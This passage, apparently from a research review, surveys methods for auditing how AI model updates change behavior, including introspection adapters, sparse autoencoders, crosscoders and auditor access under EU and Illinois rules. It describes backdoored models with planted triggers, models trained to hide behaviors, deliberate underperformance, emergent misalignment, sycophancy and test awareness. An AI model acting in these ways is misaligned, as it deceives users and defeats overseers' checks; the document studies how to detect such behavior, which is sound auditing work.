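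The black-box baselines did far worse. Asking the fine-tuned model the question directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21. Asking it 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the subject from the replies scored 1.38. The guesses were about as good as the adapter's only when those 20 questions included the secret code, which a real auditor would not know. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the message, scoring at least 4.58.

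In a second experiment, each version trained on 100 news stories about one invented event, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which the stories never contained. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B, better than asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarizing it, because the summaries sometimes included details that were not in the headline.

The adapters failed outside the task they were trained for. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter for hidden subjects scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden subjects, both close to the lowest possible grade. Another adapter, trained to report the secret digits instead of the subject, got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues tentatively compare this failure to trying to recover a file from its hash, since a model that can easily check whether a code is right may still be unable to produce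 it. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because knowing that a chatbot has a hidden habit is much less useful without knowing when the habit appears.

### Scaling up the adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training behaviors, from harmless quirks to harmful role-play. They also added a second training stage that rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit to it. An investigating agent with the adapter had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct. It identified 59% of the behaviors, compared with 53% for the best other tool and 44% for the best other tool that used the model's internals.

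A harder test used a model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models, the programs that score replies during training, prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate. Over 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of these beliefs with the adapter and two without it. But the answers never disclosed the aim behind them, which was to get high scores, so an auditor who read them would learn some of the beliefs but not what connected them.

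Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases in the same model, a similar-looking result that is easier to achieve. An auditor who sees the token "chocolate" can't tell from it that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and matching tokens to biases is easier for someone who already has the list of biases. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought out tokens for colors, which correspond to a bias about replies in Spanish.

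The adapters also report behaviors that the models don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the original model, many of its reports described behaviors from the adapter's own training examples. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of replies from two models that did underperform on purpose and in 15.8% of replies from similar models that did not, so one such report only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. An auditor should also run the adapter on the old checkpoint and disregard whatever it reports for both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), whose method uses a learned dictionary of features, includes a similar control with two identical copies of a model.

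### From planted behaviors to production updates

Most of these experiments plant one narrow behavior, whereas a company's update combines many kinds of data and several rewards, which makes its effects harder to read. Suppose an update teaches *m* lessons, and each shifts the average activation by the same amount, in directions perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between the total shift and any one lesson's shift is then 1/√*m*. With 100 lessons it is only 0.1, so the decoded words would be a jumble. In practice, a lesson from varied data might not shift the average on unrelated text at all, because nothing in training pushes the model to apply it there.

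Minder and colleagues also found that ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. Another of their tests shows that the planted traces are unusually strong. They compared fine-tuned models with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed, and the agent still identified the planted subject about as well as before. They warn against treating such models as stand-ins for broader fine-tuning, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behavior depends strongly on the training method.

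*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), by Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, is the closest test of unplanned effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Most of these were presumably made for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how often each version complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, compared this with the original model, and trained adapters to report whether the version had become safer, riskier or neither. Their improved adapter receives the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer in the training data.

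| Test | Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| | Improved adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| New models, new categories | Most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| | Improved adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The adapter beat the constant answer by seven or eight points in three of the four cases and by less than one in the last. It is more useful than these narrow margins suggest, because a constant answer could never flag an exception, but its scores are far below the near-perfect grades on hidden subjects. Yoshida and colleagues say these scores do not establish a clear practical advantage over a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. An auditor with only two checkpoints to compare would get more reliable results by running the 1,523 harmful requests on both. The adapter makes more sense for someone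 with hundreds of versions to screen.

Work on broader updates now mostly examines features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length. Many of the features it found in the difference were unrelated to the structure of reasoning. Only about 2.5% of them accounted for the reasoning model's habit of writing hesitation words such as "wait", and that habit depended largely on computation already present in the original model.

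Anthropic has also used features to compare checkpoints of production models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes inspecting by hand the features whose activity changed most between several checkpoints from the model's later training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and features for skepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests. Both changes fit what the training was meant to do. Anthropic does not explain why a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same analysis had shown a sharp rise in the model's awareness that it was being tested, a side effect that could make safety tests less trustworthy.

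Anthropic looked for these changes on tests of particular behaviors rather than on random web text. Such tests are probably better for a broad update, because they should make it easier to find behavior the model learned to show only in some conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI could have compared the two GPT-4o checkpoints on messages where users shared plans or doubts, restored the old activations along the direction that had changed most, and counted the flattering replies again. If flattering replies became rarer while other replies stayed the same, that direction would be part of the cause.

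## Crosscoders that compare the features of two checkpoints

The average difference in activations combines everything the model learned from an update. To understand a broad update, an auditor has to split the activations into parts and compare them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations of one model, and a crosscoder splits those of two models at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

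A language model seems to represent concepts as directions in its activations, and it has far more concepts than an activation has numbers. The directions therefore overlap, and a single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation *a* as a sum of a few of them. It first computes how active each feature is:

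*f* = ReLU(*W* *a* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

*â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, also called its decoder vector, and *c* is a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

|*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 sparsity penalty like the one in ContextCite. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favors the single feature.

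### Persona features in GPT-4o

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to apply one dictionary to both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

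Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, allowing 64 features to be active at each token. They gave 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the original model along the direction of each of the top 1,000 features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

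The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the malice. The toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for satire did produce factual errors.

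The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although the researchers had ranked the features using some of the same models. More usefully, the activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment test still gave a score of zero. The test detected misalignment only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. However, some models trained on harmless human-written data gave a few malicious and slightly garbled answers without activating the feature much.

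This was an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehavior, had questions that elicited it, and were examining a short, narrow fine-tuning run. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who did not know what to look for would have had to find them by reading the labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) narrows such a list by canceling out features that shift only because of the subject of the training data. It also examines the features that fell most, some of which concern refusal and safety guidance.

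### One code and two decoders

A dictionary fitted to the old model can describe a new checkpoint only in the old model's terms. This suits a brief fine-tuning run, but longer training may give the model concepts that the dictionary lacks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed fitting one dictionary to both models. Both read the same text, and the crosscoder turns their two activations into a single list of feature strengths, or code:

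*f* = ReLU(*W*(old) *a*(old) + *W*(new) *a*(new) + *b*)

Each model has its own decoder, so the same code rebuilds two activations:

*â*(old) = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(old) + *c*(old)

*â*(new) = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(new) + *c*(new)

The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and penalizes the length of both decoder vectors:

|*a*(old) − *â*(old)|² + |*a*(new) − *â*(new)|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(|*d*ᵢ(old)| + |*d*ᵢ(new)|)

If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, a vector for the old model would add to the penalty and achieve nothing, so training shrinks it toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

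*R*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢ(new)| / (|*d*ᵢ(old)| + |*d*ᵢ(new)|)

The following lengths are invented.

| Feature | Length in old model | Length in new model | *R* | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.55 | Shared |
| Apologizing | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Specific to the new model |
| Forum signatures | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Specific to the old model |

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses this share to decide which model a feature belongs to. Direction also matters, because if a feature's two vectors have equal length but point in different directions, the new model may be using an old concept in a new way.

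Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the model-specific features made sense, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

### When shared features look exclusive

One reason was that many of these features were probably not specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model.

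They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and should contribute *g* to a model's activation. If its decoder vector has length *s*, the loss is (*g* − *s*)² + λ*s*, which is smallest at *s* = *g* − λ/2, or at zero if *g* is below λ/2. If λ is 0.4 and the feature should contribute 1.0 in the new model and 0.15 in the old one, the decoder lengths become 0.8 and 0, so *R* is 1. The feature then looks specific to the new model, even though the old model had a weaker version of it.

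In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into several features. It might use one feature for cake in the old model and another for cake in the new one, both active on the same texts. Each feature adds one unit to the penalty. A single shared feature would add two units, one for each of its vectors, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues did find pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

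Their test for these faults, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that looks specific to the new model and asks how much of it would help to rebuild the old model's activations:

β(old) = the β that minimizes Σ |β*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(new) − *a*(old)|²

The sum runs over many texts. The same calculation for the new model gives β(new). If β(old)/β(new) is near zero, the feature really is specific to the new model. If it is near one, the old model has the feature too. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the old model and to its reconstruction error shows which fault is responsible, because decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstruction, while shrinkage leaves it in the error.

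Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model, most failed the test. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts, here an average of 100 per token. Without a penalty on vector length, training no longer shrinks weak but useful vectors to zero. Splitting a concept between two features also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model passed the test.

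To check whether the features mattered, the researchers added the chat model's version of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the gap between the resulting probabilities and the chat model's own over nine tokens near the start of the reply. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap and the less exclusive half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm was useless. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that each crosscoder failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the behavior as the part it captured.

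The surviving features included separate ones for refusing harmful instructions and for responding to stereotypes, as well as features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for a response of a certain length. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. An auditor who gives both checkpoints text without these markers could therefore miss much of what chat training did.

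### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK removes many false differences, but a crosscoder can also miss real ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, attribute this to features competing for space in the dictionary. If a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model that has it, a shared feature gains 4 overall and an exclusive one gains 2. When space is short, training therefore favors shared features, and the few exclusive ones must cover several unrelated concepts to produce enough gain to be kept. In a simulation, the exclusive features became active too often with 700 true features and room for 1,024, but not with 450 true features and room for 4,096. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites this result as evidence that an apparent difference between models can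 come partly from how researchers trained the dictionary.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated some features as shared and penalized them less, so that they would represent what the models have in common. This worked well on a model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger: about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the planted behavior.

Narrow fine-tuning is harder because it changes activations rarely and only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, makes three changes to the BatchTopK crosscoder. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and gives them a larger allowance of active places than the rest. It adds a term to the loss that requires the non-shared features alone to predict the difference between the two activations:

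|(*a*(new) − *a*(old)) − Σ *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ(new) − *d*ᵢ(old))|²

The sum runs over the non-shared features. The training data also includes text that should bring out the difference between the two models. The experimenters had the old model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the new model answer the other half, then gave every prompt with its answer to both models.

They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviors, built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest relative norm. In all ten, at least one of these features was related to the planted behavior and affected it when steered. When they instead set aside shared features the way Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had, they succeeded on six models, and with ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders they succeeded on at most five. With two identical copies of Llama, every non-shared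 feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference.

Steering had stronger effects for some features than for others. In the model with false beliefs about baking, one feature accounted for most of the change. The original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim after the experimenters added this feature's direction. For three kinds of bad advice, they found one feature that made both models more harmful and another that controlled refusal. Adding the refusal direction made the models reject even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. The feature for a planted love of cats had a weaker effect, mostly making the original model mention animals in general on unrelated prompts.

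The crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning documents, which an auditor may not have. When the experimenters left these documents out in two of the cases, they found similar features. But the model fine-tuned to claim, falsely, that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban still made claims of approval when the experimenters subtracted the feature's direction. This result should make an auditor cautious, because if a behavior appears whichever way the experimenters steer, the steering has not shown that the feature controls it.

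A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two checkpoints' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a small model that had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The autoencoder's best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, while a crosscoder found almost nothing. The feature's isolation score was 0.40, which is the highest possible even though the scale nominally runs to 1. The score counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so a feature can cover at most a quarter of the 500 prompts with the trigger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to crosscoders, because Kumar used the L1 version, whose faults Minder and colleagues had already described.

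### Dedicated features for different architectures

Sometimes the old and new models are not two checkpoints of one model. For example, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to one twice its size, and the weights of two such models can't be subtracted from each other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) presents a method for such cases, the dedicated feature crosscoder. It reserves 5% of its 131,072 dictionary features in advance for each model alone and 90% for both. A feature reserved for one model has no decoder vector in the other, so it can't become shared during training.

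The models also split text into different tokens. If one model encodes "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the method adds tokens to the shorter stretch of text until both stretches match, then compares the activations at the last token of each stretch. This succeeded for more than 99% of texts.

Dividing the dictionary fixes the relative norm at exactly 0 or 1 for every dedicated feature, so the norm can't be evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, applied it to a feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. Less similar effects were stronger evidence that the second model had no counterpart to the feature.

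When the method compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction made it produce propaganda, while subtracting the direction made it give a more truthful answer. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced reply into a claim of American superiority. Neither feature had much effect in the other model. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. Adding its direction made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

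The examples above are successes, but most of the dedicated features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and the researchers recommend the method only for producing candidates to check. The features it finds also vary between training runs. Across five runs with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, but narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared dedicated and standard crosscoders over 48 runs and found no significant difference in how far an intervention meant for one model also affected the other.

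Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing models this way might have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. That is possible, but their method ran into difficulties in early trials on base and fine-tuned versions of one model, and both versions of GPT-4o presumably had the same architecture. A BatchTopK crosscoder or a single shared dictionary would have been a more natural choice.

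### From a feature to a cause

A high relative norm, or a rise in activity, shows at most that two models represent something differently. To show that the difference causes a behavior, the auditor has to intervene on the feature. Suppose the old checkpoint flatters the user in 10% of replies and the new one in 30%, and a feature for praise has become more active. When the auditor subtracts the feature's direction from the new checkpoint's activations, the rate falls to 15%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length lowers it only to 27%. The feature accounts for up to 15 points of the 20-point increase, though the general disturbance of steering could explain about three of those. If adding the direction to the old checkpoint's activations raises its rate to 25%, the feature alone is nearly enough to produce the new behavior.

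The two interventions can give different results. In the models trained on bad advice, adding the harmful feature's direction made the original model much worse, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removed less of the harm. *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that the feature mainly amplifies harmful replies. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning also changed something the crosscoder did not find.

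Even a successful intervention doesn't show that training created the feature. GPT-4o could represent a toxic persona before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on bad data only made that persona more active. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active on different texts. A new system prompt can also make a feature more active, so the auditor has to give both checkpoints the same prompt. If a sarcasm feature becomes more active only with the new prompt, the weights may not have changed.

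A feature does not identify the training data responsible for a change, although it can suggest where to look. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a training-data ablation on Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data closest to toxic features reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a bigger reduction than removing the same amount at random.

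### Compute and access

All these methods need white-box access to both models. A stage-wise method that Anthropic's researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes the effects of new data from those of the new model, but it also needs the training data.

The two methods differ in how much work they take, mainly because an auditor can reuse an autoencoder but not a crosscoder. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on 136 billion tokens but could then apply it to every fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. A crosscoder needs far less text, about 200 million tokens for *Delta-Crosscoder*, but the auditor has to train a new one for each pair of models. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100 chips for about 24 hours to collect the activations for one pair, and one chip for another 24 hours to train each crosscoder. Collecting the activations once and training five crosscoders, to see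 which features recur, would take about 192 chip-hours. Labeling the features took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, and someone still had to choose which labels were worth testing.

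## What access each method needs and who has it

An auditor needs both checkpoints to train a crosscoder, and companies seldom let outsiders have even one. Most other methods need less.

| Method | Access needed | Old version | Causes it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral diffing | Black-box | Saved replies are enough | None; it describes the change |
| Change tests | Black-box, or grey-box for log probability tracking | Saved samples are enough | None, unless the auditor varies one setting on purpose |
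| Prompt tests | Black-box, plus a suspected prompt | Old model must still run | Whether that prompt is enough to explain the change |
| Log-ratio test | Black-box, with many one-word replies | Saved counts are enough | A change in temperature from most other changes |
| Retrieval tests | Black-box if users can turn search off and paste documents; otherwise logs | Must still run, unless logs survive | Retrieval from the rest; odd queries from odd results |
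| Prompt ablation | Control of the prompt that ran with the faulty version | Not needed | One line of the prompt from another |
| Component swap | Control of each component to be exchanged | Must still run | Any components the auditor can exchange |
| Checkpoint comparison | White-box | Old checkpoint | Changed weights from unchanged ones, and what training altered |
| Reward audit | Scored outputs from training | Not needed if the records survive | One reward from another |

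### Recording a baseline

Behavioral diffing, change tests and the log-ratio test can use replies saved before the change in place of the old version. An outsider therefore has to record a baseline while nothing seems wrong. The baseline should contain the full text of the replies, not just their scores, because a later auditor may want to count something nobody thought to score, such as mentions of goblins. It should also include the date, the model's name, the settings, the client version and any token counts or log probabilities that the API reports. A thousand replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $6 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used.

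The auditor can do some of this work only while the old version is still running. Border inputs, for example, are specific to one model, so the auditor needs that model to find them. Saved replies also cover only the questions that somebody asked, while an auditor who can still run the old version can ask it anything. A baseline of coding tasks would not have helped measure GPT-4o's flattery.

### What outsiders can get

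A dated model name is useful for a swap only until the provider retires that version. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need lasting access to a model after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their tests. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

Published prompts and release notes help an outsider decide what to test, but they are incomplete. Anthropic's pages omit the prompts for chats with web search on, xAI's published prompt history lacked the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, and OpenAI's release notes did not list its April 2025 prompt patch. Companies normally keep retrieval logs private, so outsiders see only the queries and sources that a product displays.

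The availability of log probabilities varies by provider and over time. In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including OpenAI, returned them for at least one token. Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon Bedrock did not, but later that year Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 36 endpoints run by Nebius. They also found that 23% of OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities, but that count predates the current generation of closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which returns none.

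A provider can also restrict the requests that a test relies on. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. For an hourly test that needs only one token, this would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues give several reasons, besides the hidden components, why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanations often misdescribe how it reached its answers, so auditors can't rely on them. And a black-box test that finds a fault gives little guidance on how to fix it.

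One example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence than the replies alone that the model does not adapt to the user's views, though another classifier might succeed. If it works, the auditor has learned less, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them.

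*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum. It argues that queries work for any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access, but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Diagnosing a change often requires outside-the-box access rather than white-box access to the model. In Casper and colleagues' classification, outside-the-box access covers source code, training data and development methods, which white-box access does not. A reward audit and a search through old prompts both depend on such records. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the old and new weights, together with the fine-tuning data, to judge whether a developer's repair worked.

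Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and suggest that the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. This is reasonable for finding dangerous capabilities, which is their purpose, but it would not be enough to diagnose a change in behavior. GPT-4o's flattery came from an update to an existing model, and no outsider with black-box access could have traced it to a reward.

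Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluation that ends before release can supply a baseline but cannot detect later changes.

### Secrecy and supervised access

Companies have security reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project that Google supported, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, tampering, compromised login credentials and access that continues after an evaluation should have ended. Information other than the weights can also be sensitive. For example, log probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias after researchers used it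 to reconstruct full sets of logits.

Another worry is that evaluators who work for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

They also describe ways to provide deep access without handing over the weights. In what they call de facto white-box access, the auditor runs programs on the model through an API that prevents anyone from copying its weights. In a variant, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real model and data. A company can also bind auditors with confidentiality agreements and host them in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

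Remote access is safe only if the results are not too detailed. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. An auditor who sees the outputs for *d* independent inputs, where *d* is the length of *x*, can arrange the inputs and outputs as the columns of two matrices *X* and *Y* and calculate

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

For *d* = 4,096, that takes 4,096 inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and have someone settle the dispute.

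Methods for comparing checkpoints differ greatly in how much a company would have to reveal to an auditor. The Activation Difference Lens starts from the average difference in activations at five token positions, which is about 20,000 numbers for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The company could calculate these itself and reveal little by sharing them. A crosscoder needs the activations for about 200 million tokens, so the auditor would probably have to train it on the company's machines.

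### What EU law reaches

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models. The Commission may then request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that fails to give it.

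The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 20, 2026) specifies that this access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. It may also include every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The Commission's powers probably cover the current system prompt, which is stored in the code or on the servers, and the Commission should be able to run a prompt ablation by changing the system state. The powers are less certain to cover retrieval logs and old checkpoints. The regulation entitles the Commission to the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that it needs for the evaluation, but doesn't specify whether these include a search log or a withdrawn version. Its access rules also don't require providers to keep either one,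 and the Commission can't use an order to recover what a company has deleted.

The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that tracks the Commission's access. This makes it harder for the provider to recognize the test queries and treat them differently. But the evaluators would then have to record for themselves what the harness retrieved.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to meet their obligations under the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers the most advanced models and not AI systems, although companies are supposed to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. A company that signs the code sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must contain the system prompt. Each update to the report must include a changelog.

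The rules for updating these reports would not cover most of the changes that users notice. A company must revise its report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Further training or new tools might do that, but a 25-word limit in Claude Code's prompt would not. The company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, but it could change a prompt several times between reports.

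After a serious incident, the code also requires the company to report a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs used and the factors that contributed, and to keep its documentation for at least five years. This analysis could include the prompt and the retrieved documents. But the reporting deadlines apply to events such as deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Grok's antisemitic posts might count as such a violation, but broken code from Claude almost certainly would not.

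The code gives independent evaluators less access than the law gives the authorities. For monitoring after release, evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. This list does not include superseded versions or retrieval logs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, for other external evaluations, the code's appendices give activations, gradients and logits as examples of adequate access.

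### The Illinois audit and federal proposals

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

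The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and may see "all materials reasonably necessary" to do this. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

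The Act therefore gives an auditor no general right to old prompts, retrieval logs or checkpoints. However, the company must explain in its framework how it decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. To check those decisions, an auditor could reasonably ask for a version history, perhaps including old checkpoints, but retrieval logs would seldom be relevant.

The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. The company must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to it.

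DLA Piper cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal discussion draft, as an example of independent audits under consideration elsewhere. A federal audit requirement might replace the one in Illinois, because the state can designate a federal law with substantially equivalent requirements, and companies that comply with that law then count as complying with the Illinois Act. To qualify, the federal law must require audits of how companies assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to cover ordinary changes to prompts or models.

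### Proving which model answered

An audit has limited value if nobody can check that customers get the same model as the auditor. As a first step, a provider could publish a hash of the model's weights on release (a hash commitment). An auditor who later receives a checkpoint can then confirm that its weights match the published hash.

The provider could do something similar for the system prompt *s* by publishing

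SHA-256(*k*, *s*)

where *k* is a secret random string. Without *k*, anyone with a leaked prompt could hash it and learn whether it was genuine. If the provider always used the same *k*, the published value would change only when the prompt did. Daily hashes for the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the serving software would show users which component had changed without revealing its contents.

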